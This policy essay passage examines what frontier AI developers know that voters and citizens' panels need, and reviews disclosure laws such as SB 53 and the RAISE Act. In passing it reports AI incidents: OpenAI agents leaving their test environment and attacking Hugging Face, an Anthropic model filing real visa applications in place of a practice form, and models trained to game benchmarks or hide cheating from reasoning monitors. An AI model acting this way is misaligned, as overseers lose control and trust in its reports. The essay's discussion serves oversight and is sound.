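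AI safety research is open to the same distortion. Suppose a company develops a new method for making models honest and tries it on ten models. It works on three and fails on seven, and the company publishes accurate papers about the three. A legislator who reads them could easily vote for a law that relies on the method. Knowing that there were ten trials would be enough for her to avoid this mistake, even without papers on the other seven. If she is wary, she might discount the three successes anyway, but she can't know by how much without knowing how many trials went unreported.

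Many unwelcome results go unpublished for innocent reasons. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists several that apply in any field: journals reject failures, few people cite them, and writing them up takes time from other work. AI researchers seldom publish negative results, even though most of them have no product to protect. So even if companies are honest, the public needs someone to make reporting failures part of the job in order to learn whether safety methods work.

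One proposal would use the prestige of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to improve what companies do publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) considers the objection that companies cannot safely release some of their tests, such as those of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Under the proposal, companies that could not meet the standard would have to make narrower claims. That is a sensible rule for a company that wants people to believe a result it cannot show them. But the conference can set rules only for papers submitted to it, and Google put its account of the training accident in its own report.

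### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) goes further and argues that people outside the companies should get the evidence as well as the conclusions. She works for METR but wrote the piece in her own name in September. Her first point is that there is no settled way to tell whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

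Cotra thinks it is too early for auditors to verify companies' safety claims, as many people want, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

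Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which seldom contain enough detail to help much. Second, scientists outside the companies could take a proper part in setting safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain from speed than company employees do, so she expects the resulting standards to balance speed and safety differently. Third, outsiders could judge the investigators. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the work was careless or the investigator too friendly with the company.

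The second benefit matters most for democratic decisions. On Christiano's account, citizens can leave the science to experts only if rival experts can examine it, and Cotra's proposal would give those rivals evidence to examine. But outsiders are not always independent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how an industry can fund researchers whose views already suit it and leave them to work as they please. Those researchers can end up with more papers and better jobs than their critics without anyone being dishonest. Publishing the evidence reduces this problem because critics without industry funding can read it too.

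Cotra accepts that investigators cannot publish everything, and METR did not release its prompts or code after investigating the Hugging Face attack. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret METR's report about as well as she can. This may be true of the evidence METR published, but readers could not look for anything METR had missed.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project makes a more radical proposal in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which is part of an imagined agreement between the United States and China to control AI development. Under "total research transparency", almost all frontier research would become public immediately, including code, algorithms and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time to run their own experiments on the newest models.

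Cotra finds the idea attractive because of her own experience. METR has had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wants to publish bears on risk, which leaves little room for open questions, such as asking a company to describe its whole training process. This is a serious objection to any scheme that selects disclosures beforehand, including the democratic-relevance test. Google's result, for example, came from re-examining an existing training run, and a legislator listing required disclosures in September would not have thought to include it.

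A list can cover some unexpected findings by naming a broad category, such as any evidence that a safety method in use has failed. The company would still decide what belonged in that category unless someone else could inspect its records. This is a reason to give outside assessors wide access to the records, which would not require publishing them all.

Cotra concedes that total transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system built on outside auditing is more likely, and she particularly favors placing assessors inside the companies.

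The AI Futures Project concedes another drawback, which is that a secret project elsewhere could use whatever the companies had to publish. It guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors published redacted reports instead, and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside secure data centres. It still prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Someone who fears secret projects more could accept these estimates and choose differently.

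Companies might also avoid safety research that could make them look bad, since they could not hide the results, a problem the group calls "safety theater". The danger is real, but secrecy does not remove it. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality products, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also said the company had deleted evidence of harm, and Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If their account of the lawyers' advice is right, Meta avoided bad news even though it had no duty to publish it. A law could address this more directly by requiring companies to do certain studies.

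### Results, or an honest summary of them?

Google's account of the training accident comes more than 90 pages into its report. Hardly any voters will read that far, and most legislators won't either. They might read a summary, and *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a suitable kind. In a risk report, a company would compile the evidence on how much catastrophic risk it poses now and in the near future, and discuss the biggest problems with its own practices. A risk report leaves more room than a safety case to admit that nobody knows whether a model is safe enough, because a safety case has to argue that it is.

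That admission can matter more than any individual result. In the earlier audit example, the test flagged 80% of unsafe models. The public could limit its audits to the flagged models because one that passed had only about a 2% chance of being unsafe. If training has taught models to do well on the test, so that it flags only 20% of unsafe models, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being unsafe, barely below the 10% chance before testing.

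| What the public does | Expected cost if the test flags 80% of unsafe models | Expected cost if it flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Audits only flagged models | 2.14 | 4.42 |
| Audits every model | 3 | 3 |

If the public still believes the 80% figure, it will keep auditing only the flagged models and lose 4.42. It would do better to ignore the test and audit every model, even though the company reported every score truthfully. A one-sentence warning that the test now misses most unsafe models would reduce that loss by 1.42, and nobody would have to read the study behind it.

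A summary is mostly enough for lay people if it covers both the measurements and how well anyone can measure the risk. But they can't tell whether a summary is honest, and its writer can soften it in many ways. For example, Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research left out the company's private doubts. Other scientists have to be able to compare the summary with the results, including the failures. Where the results are too dangerous or too valuable to publish, having several assessors with different interests check them would be safer than relying on one.

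### The model on sale and the method behind it

Results about a released model often pass the consumer test. A software company choosing a coding agent would want to know how often the agent cheats without mentioning it, particularly if the company's engineers check the work by reading the agent's reasoning. The rate for the version on sale could change which agent the company buys or how closely it checks the code. The company could not learn that rate from Google's percentages, because they come from a small run that was not part of any product.

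A voter, by contrast, can do little with the rate for one version of one agent, which its maker may replace within months. But if penalizing a model's reasoning can hide its cheating, that could change a law covering every company's models, including those no customer ever uses. Whether a safety method works is therefore mainly a question for the democratic-relevance test, and a negative result can be as useful as a positive one.

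Withholding a result does not change which test it would pass, but the decision to withhold it is a further fact about the company. People who want to contest that decision need to know that the study exists, who withheld it and why, even if there are good reasons to keep its contents secret. Research on jobs is a slightly awkward case, because an accountant might use a study of job losses to decide whether to retrain, which is a private decision but has nothing to do with buying a chatbot. Her claim to the study comes from the democratic-relevance test rather than the consumer test, since a legislature deciding how much to spend on retraining needs it as well.

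## What citizens' panels were told and what they asked for

Evidence can partly show whether developer knowledge would change what people decide. Several panels of ordinary people have spent hours or days discussing how to govern AI, and their organisers recorded which subjects the panels covered and what they wanted done.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organisers chose the members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and free to attend, and the organisers drew 40 by a lottery weighted to resemble the region's population. The weighting reduced the overrepresentation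 of people with university degrees, who made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the assembly. It could do little to make up for the nine in ten people who did not respond.

The members had the very open task of deciding which issues AI raised and proposing what to do about them. Marcel Salathé of EPFL explained AI's history, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs, and described Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova, of the Swiss organisation CH++, spoke about the transition to AI and took questions.

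This was a sensible introduction, but none of the listed topics is one of the five kinds of developer knowledge. Computing power comes closest, but a talk on how much AI needs is very different from a company's account of how it divides its chips. Some of the most useful knowledge did not exist yet. Anthropic announced Mythos five months later, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face three months after that. Members may have heard of OpenAI's 2028 goal for automating research, but not how likely the company thought it was to succeed.

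The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal AI office, long-term research funding, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI permanently eliminates jobs. Members also wanted an independent body to audit ethical practice and a task force against cybercrime. One proposal would give more money to sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people keep meeting each other.

The members did not ask AI companies to publish forecasts, test results or incident reports, but several of their proposals would be hard to carry out without this information. The right size for the cybercrime task force depends on how well models can hack, and auditors need to see records that companies keep private. The members also warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics and urged the authorities to act without delay. Companies' forecasts bear on how much time the authorities have.

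In a final questionnaire, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they had come to view AI more favourably. EPFL organised the assembly, supplied its main lecturer, and comes first among the examples in the proposal to fund research. These facts are weak evidence of bias, because 57% of the people who answered the original survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. Members could tell whether a speaker treated both sides fairly, but their neutrality score could not account for the omission of facts that neither they nor the speaker knew.

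### Two panels about how people encounter AI

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll, a method in which a sample of the public gets balanced information, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers a survey. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively.

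The participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. They considered the rights of consumers, the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems, and AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. The discussion did not cover generative AI, which includes the frontier models.

The discussion covered more than consumer choices, since a tenant whom an algorithm turns down is not its customer. She has good reason to want to know how often the system makes mistakes and whether she can appeal. But forecasts of automated research, or details of how OpenAI uses unreleased models internally, would hardly help anyone decide what a landlord owes her. The poll is therefore little evidence either way about the five kinds of knowledge.

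The following month, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise. Its *People Shaping AI* describes an online forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India, in collaboration with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

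The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* are how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Collective Intelligence Project, another group that vetted the materials, asks in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* what limits an agent should have when it acts for a user, and how to trade privacy against convenience. Both sets of questions are about products. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get the user's approval before finishing. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess.

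The demand for approval could also apply inside AI companies. Someone who wants to confirm her agent's bank transfer may also want a human to confirm an agent's changes to the next model's training code, or she may think engineers don't need that safeguard. The forum's guiding questions did not cover this choice.

Meta and its partners had an ordinary commercial reason to ask these questions, since the answers help them design agents that people will trust. The outside reviewers could catch errors or slanted sentences in the briefing, but they were much less able to add facts that only the companies had. Checking a briefing for balance also doesn't let reviewers decide what the forum is about, so Dahl's worry about control of the agenda applies even when everything on the agenda is fair.

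### Why nobody asked

These three panels do not establish that citizens can do without developer knowledge, because people will not ask for information they don't know exists. The Swiss survey also suggests that people care about matters on which companies hold much of the evidence. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the share with that level of concern about job losses. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of all choices.

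It would be just as hasty to conclude that more information from the industry would have changed the panels' proposals. The Swiss members might still have proposed a federal office, a label and more money for the scouts even if they had read every incident report in the industry. None of the three panels offers a comparison that would show whether more information would have made a difference.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976

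An older panel considered a question much closer to frontier AI governance. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant-DNA research, in which scientists cut and combine DNA from different organisms. Federal guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained dangerous material, and Harvard wanted a P3. Some Harvard biologists objected, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

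Cambridge Day (2026) recalls that residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Scientists faced questions such as whether there was zero risk, and their talk of probabilities was poorly received. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and meanwhile asked a board of residents to study the danger.

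The city manager, James Sullivan, explained Cambridge's choice of panel members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the supporters and opponents to spend their time trying to win over the neutral citizens.

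Sullivan appointed nine people, among them the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) also lists Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts sociologist close to the left-wing group Science for the People. None of the nine was a research biologist. Several had more experience of public life or medicine than people chosen by lottery would have had.

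Besides hearing lectures, the board could ask for the laboratories' plans and for reports from the committees that oversaw biological hazards at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It could also hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval. The city separately asked both universities for their committees' minutes and for permission for the health commissioner to attend meetings. The board's instructions were to examine how the laboratories would contain organisms, how anyone would check that the laboratories followed the rules, and what would happen in an accident such as a fire.

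The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. Four seven-hour days would total 28 hours, including lunch. The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones.

The council adopted nearly all of the panel's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed nine to none, with Vellucci voting in favor. It banned the most dangerous class of experiments, created a city committee to review every proposed project and inspect laboratories, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. It also required a good deal of information, much of which roughly corresponds to kinds of knowledge that AI developers have.

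| Developer knowledge | What Cambridge asked for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability findings | Tests of whether the altered organisms resisted common antibiotics |
| Incident records | Reports of unusual illness among laboratory workers, and a way for staff to report violations |
| Internal deployment | Plans of the laboratories, a manual of all procedures, and every research proposal |
| Safety research | Monitoring of whether organisms escaped and survived in workers' bodies |

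Nothing in the board's review clearly corresponds to AI developers' forecasts. Scheffler quotes the board's view that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside its task, so it judged the proposed experiments and did not address the technology's longer-term future.

Recombinant DNA in Cambridge was a research tool, not a product for sale, and the people at risk were laboratory workers and neighbours. The board could not have looked only at what customers needed, because there were none. Similarly, an AI model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers.

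Technical information reached the final rules. For example, the board required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, an idea that Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, traces to a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, the businessman and former mayor who by then chaired the board, explained that the government might later move some experiments from P4 laboratories down to P3, and that the weak strain was an extra precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

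The biochemist Matthew Meselson thought this requirement would have been safe enough for P4 work, implying that it was excessive for P3. David Baltimore of MIT complained that the ordinance forbade work that he wanted to do and that federal rules allowed. Still, the board impressed both Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research altogether. Praise from experts on both sides of the dispute is fair evidence that the lay board understood what it heard.

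Cambridge therefore counts somewhat against Brennan's pessimism about voters. It also fits poorly with Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts, since the strength of a laboratory's bacteria is clearly a question about means. But it is only one case, and its nine members were hand-picked and had about a hundred hours each, while an electorate is not selected and does not have that much time.

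The board also had advantages that a panel on frontier AI would lack. There were Nobel laureates on both sides, and some Harvard professors spoke publicly against the university's laboratory. The federal guidelines were published. Harvard and MIT had a strong reason to answer the board's questions, because a moratorium was in force and the city might have made it permanent. The Swiss assembly could not have delayed any company's training run, so a company would have lost nothing by ignoring its questions.

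The board had good access, but its questions were incomplete. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, thinks people at the time overestimated some dangers and ignored bioterrorism, because almost all the discussion was about accidental release. Records from the universities' safety committees would not have corrected that. A panel on AI that studied only incident records could make the same error, since records of models escaping by themselves are of little help in judging what a malicious user could do with one.

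### Should an assembly judge incidents at all?

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues for keeping assemblies away from much of this material, because diagnosing a technical incident needs speed and expertise, and giving an assembly the details could spread dangerous information. The paper considers assemblies well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing, after an incident, whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

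The argument about speed is convincing. Cambridge's board spent months considering a laboratory that was not yet finished, but nobody should have waited that long to find out how OpenAI's agents had left their test environment. The Cambridge example partly answers the argument about expertise. The danger depends on which details the assembly gets, as it did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

Xiyue's more modest role for citizens' panels would still require knowledge that developers hold. An assembly reviewing OpenAI's decision to resume its tests before the attack on Hugging Face would need to know who made the decision and what they knew about the earlier alarms, though it would not need details of the exploits. Setting an acceptable level of risk also requires facts, as Brennan argued about setting aims in general.

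### What people choose in a survey

In a much larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults which kinds of AI regulation they prefer. The survey ran in December 2025, with at least 2,000 respondents in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

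Safety mattered most to people, who chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56% of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

Some countries differed from the averages. In China, the preference for safety was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

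Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies do not match what citizens want. That seems right about safety in the United States, where official policy has stressed innovation. The conclusion goes too far on the other two choices, where preferences were weak and people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint.

The experiment does not measure what information people need. Everyone read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing, and nobody got a company's forecast or an incident report. Its topics were AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so it is more about how AI is used than how companies develop it.

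People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, which suggests that information about risk might matter. If evidence from inside a company changed someone's view of the risk, it might also change which rules they prefer. But people who already favour strict rules may describe AI as risky for that reason, so the evidence might not change their preference. The survey found that the two attitudes occur together, but it cannot show whether one causes the other.

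### An experiment that would test the need

To find out whether a kind of developer knowledge changes what citizens conclude, organisers would have to choose at random which groups receive it. They could recruit a large sample and divide it into small groups. Every group would get the same general briefing, hear the same experts, and answer the same question, such as whether the law should require outside tests before a company uses a new model internally. Some groups would also get one of the five kinds of developer knowledge, such as incident records or a forecast. The comparison groups would get extra reading of the same length on another subject, so that the amount of reading could not explain a difference in conclusions.

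People in Stanford's control groups answer the survey without deliberating, so comparing them with participants shows the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, but not which fact in the briefing made a difference. Menon and Zhang varied a single fact, the forecast date, but without deliberation.

Such an experiment would have to be large because people in the same group influence one another, so their answers provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Suppose each group has ten members whose answers are modestly correlated (0.1), and half the comparison groups' members favour testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, the organisers would need about 32 groups for each version of the briefing. Testing five kinds of knowledge against a comparison version would therefore take about 1,900 people, nearly four times as many as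 in the agents forum. With 500 people, they could compare only two or three versions and would probably miss a change smaller than about 20 percentage points. An experiment with 1,900 people would be expensive but not unreasonable if the groups met online.

Companies have already published most of the material. Organisers could use the August reports on Hugging Face, Anthropic's account of Mythos, OpenAI's figures on its own agents, and Google's description of its training accident. A forecast with probabilities would be harder to find, and a company would have to supply it. Some people in the comparison groups will have read about these events in the news, so organisers should ask everyone beforehand what they know.

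They should also ask each participant whether she would change which AI products she uses or how she uses them. If figures on internal deployment changed participants' opinions about the law but not about their subscriptions, that would be direct evidence that the democratic-relevance test and the consumer test select different kinds of knowledge. If every kind of knowledge changed both answers equally, or changed neither, the distinction would matter much less in practice than in theory.

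Organisers could also find out what records people would want for contesting a decision by letting every group request more of them twice, once at the start and again after seeing a list of what companies hold. If a group requests nothing at first but asks for incident logs after seeing the list, this shows that it made no request earlier because it didn't know what it could ask for.

A result of no change would be harder to interpret, because the groups might have found the knowledge irrelevant or might not have believed it. Disbelief is plausible, since only one Swiss respondent in ten trusts technology companies. To tell these explanations apart, some groups could get a finding from the company alone and others the same finding confirmed by an outside assessor.

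Information can also change people's minds for the worse. A vivid account of one break-in could persuade a group that such attacks happen every week. Organisers could test for this by giving some groups only the account and others both the account and the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong. If the groups with the number reached different conclusions from those without it, a legislature would have a good reason to require companies to publish that number with any such account.

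## What current laws make companies disclose, and to whom

The Swiss and American panels asked for almost none of what AI companies know, but several governments already have lists of what the companies must disclose. These lists also settle who receives the information, which the democratic-relevance test leaves open.

California came first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

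The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

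A framework sets out a company's plans and contains no findings about any model. It is useful to voters mainly for holding the company to its word, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. But because the company writes the framework, it can keep its commitments vague enough that they are hard to violate.

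New York's and California's requirements for frameworks are very similar, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York's regulator may therefore have better grounds to reject a framework that states only general principles.

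Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Customers would want to know all of this, but hardly any of it could change how someone votes. Only large developers must add information a voter might use: summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A company that spends billions on research but does not yet earn much would not count as large, so it could release a frontier model without publishing any of this risk information.

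Anthropic had argued for a law of this kind a few months earlier in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It reasoned that published frameworks and test summaries would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted, and that a legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily. Anthropic already published such documents, so the duty would be less of a burden for it than for some rivals, but Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the worry about voluntary disclosure was reasonable.

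All three states let companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies can redact a trade secret even if the public needs it to make a decision, because the laws do not weigh that need against the secret's commercial value.

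### Where each kind of knowledge goes

The table applies the three state laws to the five kinds of developer knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | To the public | To a regulator only | To nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Nothing | Nothing | Predicted capabilities, dates, probabilities and computing plans |
| Dangerous-capability findings | How the company sets its thresholds, and a summary of its risk results when it releases a model | Findings about unreleased models, if the company includes them in its summaries of internal-use risk | Full test results, and any finding about an unreleased model that the summaries omit |
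| Incident records | Anonymous yearly totals | Reports of critical safety incidents | Near misses, most other incidents, and the number of test runs |
| Internal deployment | How the company plans to manage the risk | Summaries of its risk assessments, usually every three months | How much it uses its models, for what, and who reviews the work |
| Safety research | Whatever appears in the framework or the release report | Nothing further | Failed methods and unpublished studies |

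The right-hand column contains much of what could change a public decision. The laws work best for a model the company is about to sell. They don't cover forecasts, which legislators need when deciding when an inspection agency must be ready, or failures of safety methods, even though the frameworks may rely on those methods.

This pattern has an innocent explanation, since a release is easy to write into a statute. It also ties the public's main source of findings to a sale, so no transparency report would ever have been due for the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

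California has companies publish their reports, while the EU's AI Act has them make similar disclosures directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

When California law requires a company to publish information, people in other countries can read it too. A confidential report to California or the EU isn't available to everyone in this way, so each government has to ask for its own.

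### What officials may pass on

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from its public records law. The legislature says these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold parts of a report for a time, but the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so it still applies after the company has fixed any flaw the report describes.

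What companies tell a state agency also does not necessarily reach elected representatives. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they do not have to. The summaries of internal-use risk are not among the documents they may send, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. A state legislator voting on whether to limit automated AI research would have no right under SB 53 to read what companies had told the state about it. New York's office may send both incident reports and these summaries to other government bodies, which must also keep them from the public.

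California, New York and Illinois will also each produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents. California's reports begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. They will cover only incidents serious enough to meet the legal definition, so they won't give legislators the counts they need to decide how many inspectors to hire. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the definition. Unless they reverse that decision, the state's first report will leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. If that report gives a total of zero, readers could easily conclude that little went wrong that year.

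New York's office can consider new publication requirements by regulation, including for information about what happened after an incident. SB 53 does not give California's office this power. If New York's office uses it, New Yorkers could learn much more without another vote in the legislature.

Employees may also disclose information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger to the public. This new protection does not cover telling a newspaper, so a whistleblower's information goes to officials first and may never reach the public.

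### Is it enough to tell officials?

The argument for confidential disclosure starts from the fact that officials, rather than voters, write testing standards and order companies to shut down models. Officials can also question a company and keep dangerous details secret. Confidentiality was appealing when the companies discovered weaknesses in cryptography, since few people wanted them to publish the method of attack.

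*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme along these lines. Details of current and upcoming training runs would go only to government. Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that shared information of their own. The scheme excludes the public, but it covers far more than the state laws do, including near misses and cases in which a company's procedures failed. Companies will presumably tell a small audience things they would fight hard to keep from the public.

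For a single decision, a good regulator may be nearly all the public needs. In the earlier audit example, the expected cost was 3 if the public audited every model and 1.2 if it knew which models were unsafe and audited only those. A regulator that learned this in secret and always acted on it would also reduce the cost to 1.2. The cost would rise to only 1.58 if the regulator ignored one bad finding in ten, but to 3.1 if it ignored half. The public would then do better with no disclosure and a rule to audit every model.

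Voters cannot tell which kind of regulator they have if both the findings and the regulator's response are secret. This is the strongest reason for giving voters some evidence directly. Electing representatives to handle technical matters does not solve this, because voters then have to judge the representatives, and they cannot tell a legislator who ignored a warning from one who never received any.

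Kolt and colleagues require the government bodies that receive companies' reports to be competent, secure, able to act, and independent. The independence of American officials is now in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal government's AI standards centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone changed a finding. But a company's reports are less useful as a check on government if the government's own technical staff are under political pressure, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

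The federal government has also been setting up confidential arrangements. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remained confidential. In October, the White House's AI task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting these incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

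Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody was hurt, and the incident would probably not count as critical under the state laws, but it would interest anyone deciding whether models under test should have internet access. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

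*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but the European rules do not require an independent investigation. Most of what the public knows about why the agents attacked comes from an investigation that OpenAI invited.

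Outside groups have also corrected the companies' statements. METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, and METR corrected Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research. A regulator with the same documents might have noticed both errors, but only if it had the right staff, enough time and a willingness to contradict the company. Publication lets anyone with those three things look for errors.

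Neither argument supports sending everything to one audience. Officials should get the details that would be dangerous to publish, and the public should get enough to judge what officials did with them. A regulator could publish the date and general type of each report it received and whether it took any action. That would tell an attacker almost nothing useful, but it would let a reporter ask, for example, why six reports had led to no inspections.

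### Belfield's division between the public and trusted actors

Sixteen AI companies accepted a similar division in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open about how they manage risk unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. The promise requires companies to weigh a secret against the public's interest in it, which the state laws' redaction rules do not require.

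*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) applies the promise to eight kinds of information that a company has before it trains a model, including when training will start and finish, how much computing power it will use, what the data contain, and how capable the company expects the model to be. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so writing up this information would cost little compared with the run itself.

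The model's expected capability is a forecast, and the state laws don't require companies to disclose forecasts. Belfield argues that publishing it would help people assess the model's capabilities and risks, and would make the company more accountable. The other figures would help outsiders check the forecast. If a company predicted modest capability but planned to use ten times as much computing power as before, they could ask it to explain.

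Belfield distinguishes between whether a company's security is adequate and how it works. The company could tell the public whether its defences are good enough to meet its commitments, and give the full details only to the government. This would protect the details, but the public would have only the company's word on whether the defences were good enough, unless the government was willing to confirm it.

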